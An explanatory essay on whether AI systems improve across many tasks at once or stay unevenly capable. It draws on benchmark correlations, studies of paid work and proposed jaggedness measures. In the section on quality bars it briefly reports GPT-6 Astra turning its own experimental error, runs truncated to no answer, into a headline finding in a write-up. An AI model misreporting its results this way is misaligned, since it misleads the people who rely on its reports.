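# Broad capability in AI: whether systems improve across many tasks at once, and what a minimal threshold would require

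## What it means for an AI system to be broadly capable

Broad capability is the ability of one AI system to do many different kinds of work to a useful standard. Many forecasts of AI's economic effects assume a system that can do most office work, whereas earlier software could do only what it was built for. Researchers disagree about whether current systems are becoming broadly capable. Some see ability rising on nearly every task at once, while others see expert results alongside failures that a competent trainee would avoid. Results from 2026 offer some support for both views.

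GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The best result on paid work is far lower. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, ran new models on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. The group's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, and that human judges rated its work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks its staff do regularly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees,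 although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of general capability.

These percentages are not on the same scale, so they should not be subtracted from one another. The mathematics figure is the developer's own and comes from a corrected version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and withdrew 7, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Even a full score on that test would leave many mathematical problems unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each, and it settled two of them (3%). Since mathematicians had settled none of the 68, this may well be a more remarkable result than the Tier 4 score.

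### Tasks, jobs and the quality bar

A task is a unit of work with a result that someone can judge, such as drawing a chart from a table of figures. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. The difference matters because AI systems take over tasks one at a time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch dropped chart-making from an earlier round of its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step, but a chart is only one step in a researcher's work, and the models failed the tasks that stayed in the evaluation. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, but concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one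 task among many.

Whether a system has "done" a task depends on the quality bar, the standard an output must meet to count as a success. The leading models in Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the items on which Epoch would assess an employee. Hong and colleagues still call this a failed task, because Epoch would reject or send back every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. The missed items can matter more than the rest. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped the amount of text they could produce so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so anyone relying on the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion.

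Tests differ widely in how strictly they score AI systems. Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The scoring method can change how far apart two models appear. By the figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on the first test and passes more than twice as often on the second. Part of that contrast must come from the subject matter, since only the second test is wholly legal, but strict scoring tends to magnify small differences in error.

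### Capability, reliability and breadth

Capability is what a system can achieve on a task at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system able to do a set of tasks should get credit for that ability even where law, ethics or custom keep it out of use. "System" here includes the software around the model, so two systems built on the same model can score differently. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with one such layer of software and 62.7% with the neutral layer that the test's organisers apply to every developer, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

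Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats the task, rewords the request or changes the conditions, and how bad its failures are. An average score leaves out most of this. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. Its average could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The difference would matter to a finance department, which could learn what to keep away from the model in the first case but would have to treat any answer as possibly wrong in the second.

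Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance, which is close to the definition Morris and colleagues use. Breadth therefore can't be measured until someone sets that level, and it shrinks as the level rises. For example, a system might produce usable first drafts on many tasks but finished professional work on only a few.

A single index also cannot show how broadly capable a system is. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Lee breaks the index down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, so a firm that chose its programming assistant by the overall number would have picked the weaker one.

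### Two systems with the same average

An average doesn't show how success varies across tasks. In an invented example, two systems both average 70% over ten tasks. The even system succeeds 70% of the time on each task, while the uneven system always succeeds on seven and always fails on the other three. We assume that a system can take over a job alone only if it completes every task in the job to the quality bar with nobody checking, and that success on one task is independent of success on the next. The table gives each system's chance of completing one round of a job without a failure.

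| Job | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| One task, from the seven | 70% | 100% |
| Five tasks, all from the seven | 17% | 100% |
| Five tasks, one of them from the three | 17% | 0% |
| All ten tasks | 3% | 0% |

The uneven system can take over any job that uses only its seven tasks, but no others. The share of jobs it can take over falls as jobs contain more tasks. Ten tasks make 45 possible pairs, and the system can handle 21 of them, or 47%. They make 252 possible sets of five, and the system can handle 21 of those, or 8%. It can't take over any job with eight or more tasks. Real jobs don't combine tasks at random, however. If the seven tasks all belonged to programming, the system might cover many programming jobs and hardly any others.

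The even system cannot take over any of the tasks unsupervised unless the employer accepts three failures in ten. With some supervision, it can become much more reliable. Where failures are easy to spot and retrying takes little effort, as with code that either passes its tests or does not, allowing up to five attempts raises its success rate on each task to 99.8% and its chance of completing all ten to about 98%. Retrying does not help the uneven system, and its employer still needs a person for the three tasks it cannot do.

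Whether a second attempt helps depends on what the 70% measures. If the system with even scores always fails on the same hard 30% of cases, it will fail on them again. If the 70% is partial credit, like Epoch's 65%, every output falls short of the bar and the system completes none of the ten tasks.

### Narrow and general AI

The distinction between narrow and general AI predates current models. According to Morris and colleagues, Mark Gubrud coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. Its opposite, narrow AI, matches or beats people at a specific task but cannot transfer that skill to other tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) gives two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the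 world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not readily apply that skill to another problem without substantial human reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! but would also have needed significant reprogramming to work in health care or a call centre.

*What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a "Kludge AI" built by combining the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. More hardware could improve it in many areas at once, so that its scores rose and fell together, much as human test scores do. The essay still does not count it as generally intelligent, because it might be unable to transfer what it learns in one area to another, or to handle more or less arbitrary new problems. Scores that rise together in today's systems therefore do not by themselves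 show that one skill is helping another.

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, claimed in a 2005 article (quoted by Adams and colleagues) that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate special-purpose program for each. His "employment test" requires AI programs to have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. Nilsson had first required programs to actually perform the jobs, but he relaxed this to the ability to automate them, in part because many present jobs will probably disappear anyway.

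MIRI suggests making the test concrete with a fixed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI admits that this is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But it argues that an unusually skilled person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime of training for each, and that a general system should learn much faster than that.

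Nilsson's two formulations differ more than they appear to. The uneven system in the example above can do most of the ten tasks, so it meets a standard that counts tasks, but it can do only one in twelve of the possible five-task jobs.

### Whether capability spreads, and how much is enough

Disputes about broad capability mix an empirical question, whether capability spreads across tasks as systems improve, with a question about where to draw the line for calling a system broadly capable. On one view, capability does spread. Results on very different tests rise together, so a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, explains much of the variation between models. Others hold that progress stays jagged, meaning much more uneven than a person's abilities, with the largest gains where developers can easily grade the results. In line with this view, Hong and colleagues found the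 models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that calls for judgment. A middle position holds that gains carry over to similar tasks but shrink as tasks become less alike. These views conflict less than their advocates sometimes suggest, because average performance can rise on every kind of task while the gaps between tasks stay wide.

The other question is how much breadth, at what quality and reliability, a system needs to count as broadly capable. There is no agreed minimum. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough without reliable correctness. Legg's "minimal AGI" requires the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, while OpenAI's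 charter sets the more demanding standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the arrival of AGI. According to Live Science, the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 responded that a top score on their puzzles does not prove that a system is AGI. Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

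Breadth may hardly matter for some purposes. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most advanced models bring the best return on their cost. *GDPx*, their test from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, therefore covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on the test.

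## The case that capability rises across many tasks together

Two kinds of research support the view that AI systems improve on most kinds of work at once. Some researchers compare many models on many tests and find that models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Others ask experienced workers to grade AI output on tasks from their own occupations, and report that newer models do better in most fields and on both short and long tasks.

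### Why test scores move together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between every pair of tests a positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*. Statisticians look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance, meaning the differences between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance among people.

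Language models show the pattern more strongly. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to rank their models. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. Epoch AI measured how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models using rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. Models' order on a coding test therefore predicts their order on a mathematics test almost as well as their order on another coding test.

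*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds even closer agreement in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. One operator runs every test on that leaderboard in the same way, so differences in test conditions matter less. Across twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.79, and no pair was negatively correlated. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, compared with the 8% expected from twelve unrelated tests. The measured share is close to the 81% expected if every pair had a correlation of 0.79, since the first component of *K* tests with the same pairwise correlation *r* accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K* of the variance.

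Other samples show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first of up to three factors explained almost 70%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ryan Kearns describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6%. The methods differ, so the differences between these percentages mean little.

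Researchers agree less on what remains once they have accounted for the general factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions are enough to predict the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The first ranks models by overall ability, and the second separates benchmarks by subject. Other researchers have found three or eight factors, and Zhu points out that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

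A correlation between tests compares models with one another and does not show how good any of them is. Suppose three models score 20%, 30% and 40% on one test and 90%, 93% and 96% on another. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the best model still fails most of the first test. The positive manifold is good evidence that models ahead on one test tend to be ahead on most others, but it does not show how far apart a model's best and worst results are.

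### Turning many tests into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement between tests. Recent models all score near 100% on easy tests and old models all score near zero on hard ones, so neither kind of test can separate the models in both groups. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, describes how to place models and tests on one scale using models scored on several tests. The index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

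Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It compares WeirdML, a test with unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, an older relative of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. For GPT-6 Astra, at 166, the formula gives 84% and 99%.

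This equation states the broad view without qualification. When *C* rises, the expected score on every benchmark rises, and no term represents improvement in one field alone. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that actual scores match the index's predictions very well. The simplification fails when comparing models of similar overall capability, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which lead in different fields.

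### Tests of paid work

Zhu also tested whether this pattern holds for paid work as well as exam questions. Four of the twelve benchmarks stand in for professional or multi-step work, including GDPval, which compares AI output with professionals' work products. If economic work needed a distinct ability, these four should correlate more closely with each other than with the academic tests, and form a separate factor. They did not do so under the rule Zhu fixed before the analysis.

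Zhu also tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. A single number, the simple average of those eleven scores, explained 77% of the differences between models on the benchmark left out, while release timing and scale explained only 46%. Allowing for several factors raised the 77% to 81%. The eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks, so the result does not show that academic tests alone would predict economic scores equally well.

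### Rising tides and crashing waves

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of a far wider range of work than any of these benchmarks covers. They contrast two ways AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, giving the workers who do them little warning. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually across most tasks.

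The team distinguishes the two patterns by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Longer tasks tend to have more steps, and one serious error can spoil the result. If errors compound in this way, success falls steeply with length, and each better model suddenly makes somewhat longer tasks feasible. If success falls only slightly with length, better models improve on short and long tasks together.

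The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. GPT-4 screened 18,786 of them and kept the 11,768 on which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each a self-contained request of about 150 words. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. For each example, five of 41 models wrote an answer of at most 700 words. The models date from June 2023 to August 2025.

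The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person and graded the answers, and nobody told them that AI had written these. The team threw out and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected, because raters had failed attention checks, contradicted themselves or rushed. The final set holds 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

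- 1 to 3: the answer needs substantial or complete rework.
- 4 to 6: the answer is useful after edits.
- 7: the answer is minimally sufficient without edits.
- 8: the answer matches the work of an average worker.
- 9: the answer is better than that.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. An employer who wants better work than an average employee's would accept fewer than half as many answers as one who only needs usable work.

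### How success changes with task length

Mertens and colleagues fit the equation

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α* + *β* log₁₀ *T*))),

where *T* is the time the task takes a person. The slope *β* measures how much the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, change when a task becomes ten times longer. For a score of at least 7 the slope is −0.27. At a success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in length costs about 6.6 percentage points.

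The MIT study estimates a slope of −1.08 from data published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In the table, the middle column follows the study's fitted curve, and the right-hand column applies the steeper METR slope to the same starting point, a 63% success rate on one-hour tasks.

| Time the task takes a person | Slope −0.27 | Slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
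| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference. One is that METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but the slope is still −0.99 without the shortest ones. Another is that raters misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They find the kind of work a more plausible explanation. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, whereas many office tasks have a range of acceptable answers.

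A flat curve is weaker evidence of breadth than the image of a tide suggests, because tasks differ in more than length. Here, the curve fitted to length predicts success barely better than a constant rate would (pseudo-R² = 0.005). The curve would be just as flat if models always succeeded at six tasks in ten and always failed at the other four, as long as both groups were spread evenly over all lengths. The study cannot distinguish that pattern from one where models are about equally likely to succeed at any task, because it has about one rating per answer and did not run the same model repeatedly on the same example.

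### Job families and newer models

The breakdown by type of work is more direct evidence about breadth. Success rates range from 49.8% to 69.0% across the 22 job families, seven of which appear in the table.

| Job family | Score of at least 7 | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
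| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Educational instruction and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Repair work ranks first because the study tests only what a model can deliver as text, not physical work such as fixing a boiler. Lawyers may also be stricter raters than mechanics, which could exaggerate or understate the differences between job families. Even so, there is no field in which models nearly always fail. The effect of task length varies more. Success falls measurably as tasks get longer in half of the families, most steeply in personal care and service (a slope of −0.39). In the other half, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

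The strongest evidence for the rising tide comes from comparing older and newer models. Models from 2025 have almost the same slope as those from 2023 and 2024 (−0.28 against −0.27), but their whole curve is higher, so they do better on short and long tasks alike. Performance rose by similar amounts in most job families. Model size had a less even effect. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and by less on long ones.

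The best models of the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks of about an hour and a half, and the best models of the third quarter of 2025 succeeded on more than 70%. At this pace, according to the study, the failure rate halves every two to three years.

Mertens and colleagues project success rates by assuming that the log-odds keep rising by about 0.41 each year, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. At that rate, a task with a success rate of 60% would reach 69% after one year and 77% after two. For minimally sufficient work, the best models had success rates of 44% to 67% on most tasks in the second quarter of 2024, and these would rise to between 88% and 97% by 2030. The projected ranges for 2030 are 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality.

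The authors treat these figures as an upper bound, since developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the past rate. The forecast also extends a trend of little more than two years, based on models released by August 2025, several years further. Near 100%, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, although a second functional form gave similar results.

### How much of the correlation comes from release dates

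The obvious objection to the general factor is that old models do badly on almost every test and new models do well, so any two tests will correlate even if they measure unrelated skills. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because older children are taller and know more words. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of years will show higher correlations, and one of its 15 benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

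Researchers can check this by removing from each score the part that release date predicts. Krakauer and Zhu both did this, and the table shows how large the first dimension was before and after. Krakauer's figures are shares of all variance and Zhu's are shares of the variance the tests have in common, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 5 tests, 19 models | 90% | 77% |
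| Krakauer, 4 tests, 22 models | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, 12 tests, 96 model settings | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 12 tests, 89 separate models | 90.2% | 66.1% |

Release dates account for a noticeable part of the general factor, but most of it remains after adjusting for them. All of Krakauer's pairwise correlations stay positive, and in Zhu's data the standard test still retains exactly one factor. The size of the drop is uncertain, with Zhu's 95% interval for the 96 model settings running from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

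The adjustment may also remove too much. Newer models have better data and training methods, and if those methods improve many skills at once, the shared improvement supports the broad view. Zhu therefore does not treat the date-related part as noise. The adjusted figures are more useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, while the unadjusted figures are more useful to someone asking whether the field as a whole is improving at many tasks.

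### A weakening general factor

A second difficulty, raised by Krakauer, is that the general factor may be getting weaker. The analysis groups models by period and uses four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. It falls to 80% for seven models from the next six months and to 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer's explanation is that developers first followed the same approach of building ever larger models, then diverged as some built models that reason at length before answering.

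The last figure rests on four models, too few for the usual significance test, and Krakauer calls the second factor suggestive at most. Another possible explanation is that top models were by then close to full marks on several of these tests. When almost every model scores above 90%, chance differences decide their order and correlations shrink. In Zhu's July 2026 snapshot, which uses newer and harder tests, the first component still explains 79% of the variance, though the snapshot also covers a longer span of release dates.

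The earlier part of the decline is harder to dismiss. When a fifth test, of graduate-level science, is added, the share falls from 92% to 77% between the first two periods. Each period has seven models, and the general factor is statistically significant in both. Models from the same few months probably did become less alike, but one dimension still dominated.

Krakauer also subtracts the general component, finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems, because the subtraction itself tends to make the correlations negative. The five tests have almost equal weight in the general component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. Such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the skills are, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The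 pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### One ability or many investments

A general factor, however strong, could have more than one cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability drives results on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds, as they would for MIRI's "Kludge AI".

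Epoch finds slight evidence that whether capabilities rise together depends on what developers choose to work on. In its broader collection of benchmarks, the first component accounts for only about half of the variance. A second, borderline-significant component separates models that are good at operating computers from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" because several Claude models sit at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

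If developers have the money and training data to work on every task, capability will rise broadly even if getting better at one task doesn't help with any other. Broad progress would then depend on continued investment, and tasks that nobody pays to improve may fall behind.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that capability tests correlate strongly with one another, but only weakly or even negatively with safety tests, which cover matters such as bias and privacy. An employer who needs an assistant to keep information private therefore cannot infer from a high capability score that it will.

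### The tasks outside the MIT sample

The MIT study also has a selection problem, because it includes only tasks that GPT-4 classified as suitable for a language model. This screen removed 37% of the tasks on the O*NET list. If every removed task counted as a failure and the tasks still unrated resembled the rated ones, the success rate would drop from 60% to about 38%. Even 38% may be too high, because many of the remaining tasks are only partly text and the study tests only the written part.

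The study also leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues, because each request had to contain all the information the model needed. Raters estimated that some of the tasks would take a person days, but answers could not exceed 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that this limit should lower success rates most on long tasks and so make the curve steeper. But short answers may also hide errors that days of real work would expose, which would flatten the curve. Success rates are far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which tests complete freelance projects.

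Mertens and colleagues reply that they do not claim rapid automation of all human work. They expect many jobs to be reorganised rather than to disappear, with AI taking the written tasks and people keeping the physical and interpersonal ones. Their threshold of a 10% time saving is well below the 50% that earlier researchers used, and it let in tasks from nearly every occupation. Screening tasks this way can raise the average success rate, but it does not explain why newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones, or why most job families improved by similar amounts. For written work that fits into a single request, the evidence that capability rises across many tasks together is fairly strong.

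## The case that capability stays uneven

Mertens and colleagues tested written answers to self-contained requests, the kind of work that suits language models best. Researchers who expect capability to stay uneven look at a wider range of tasks and compare each result with what people can do. They accept that systems are improving on most tasks, but they argue that the systems' strengths and weaknesses remain so unlike a person's that success on one task is a poor guide to success on another that looks similar or even easier. If they are right, an employer could see average performance rise for years and still not know which jobs the system can take over.

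### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the idea of uneven capability to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that AI systems could outperform people at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. Reasoning took relatively little computation, whereas perception, which people manage without effort, took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples, but it was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

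The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Dell'Acqua's team called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". People could not tell which side of it a task was on from how hard the task seemed.

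That result concerns the models of 2023, and many tasks that were beyond the frontier then may well be inside it now. The experiment is still good evidence that professionals can misjudge where a system will fail, but it doesn't show where today's systems fail. A safety report cited in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) gives more recent examples of failure, including some forms of counting, spatial reasoning and recovering from errors in longer tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists another kind of unevenness from the research literature, in which giving a model more reasoning steps lowers its accuracy.

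### A jaggedness index

Until recently "jagged" was only a description. Morris, Altman and their colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure it, which starts by putting every test on a human scale. For each task *i*, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much people differ from one another:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

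A result of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. The team then clips extreme values at a limit such as 3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *z̄* is the model's average. A system that is two standard deviations below people on every task gets a *J* of 0, as does one that is two above on every task. With a limit of 3, *J* can be at most 3, which happens when a system is at the upper limit on half of the tasks and at the lower limit on the rest.

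People are also better at some tasks than others, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a large group of people, either the adult population or experts in each task. They count the model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the group's pattern.

The team's worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which human contestants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

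| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 standard deviations in visual reasoning and only 0.30 in mathematics, so its scores were closer together than the older model's, and *J* fell by 0.60.

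### What two tasks can show

The example shows that one weakness shrank from one model to the next, but it cannot show whether Gemini became less jagged overall. The team offers it only to illustrate the method. Suppose both models scored −2 on a third test. The index would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would count as slightly more jagged, because its strengths would be further from a weakness that had not changed.

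The result also depends on the tests' maximum scores and the choice of human baselines. Full marks on AIME would give 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve. A model with full marks on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, even if its mathematical ability far exceeded what AIME can measure. The mathematics baseline comes from expert contestants, while the visual one comes from the general public. If both came from the general public, both models would look much stronger in mathematics and therefore more jagged.

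A fuller index needs an agreed list of tasks, and the team considers three kinds. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has a manageable ten to twenty entries but may not predict practical usefulness. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret but can be enormous. ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue, has about 14,000. A list based on what people already use AI for always lags behind new developments. Two careful researchers could choose different lists and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

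Results on paid work show how little the example's two tests cover. Preview versions of the same two Gemini models were also tested on the Remote Labor Index. The older model completed two projects (0.83%) and the newer one completed three (1.25%), although the newer model was by then above the human average on both of the example's tests.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI system can finish whole freelance projects to a client's satisfaction. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) as a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. It kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project includes the client's brief,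 the input files, the professional's finished work, how long the work took and its price.

Together, the projects are worth $143,991. The median project cost $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The averages are higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because some projects were very large. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. One client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and asks for a clean floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

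The team left out physical work, work that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take a long time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking). The score therefore covers only part of remote work, and that part is probably easier for AI than remote work as a whole.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. They score it 1 if it fails the brief, 2 if it meets the professional standard and 3 if it exceeds that standard. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or 3 by majority vote of three evaluators. The team still relies on human evaluators because an automated judge greatly overrated the newest models.

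Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but when 97% of projects fail, two evaluators who each passed a random 3% would also agree about 94% of the time. A better check would be how often evaluators agree on the projects that at least one of them passed.

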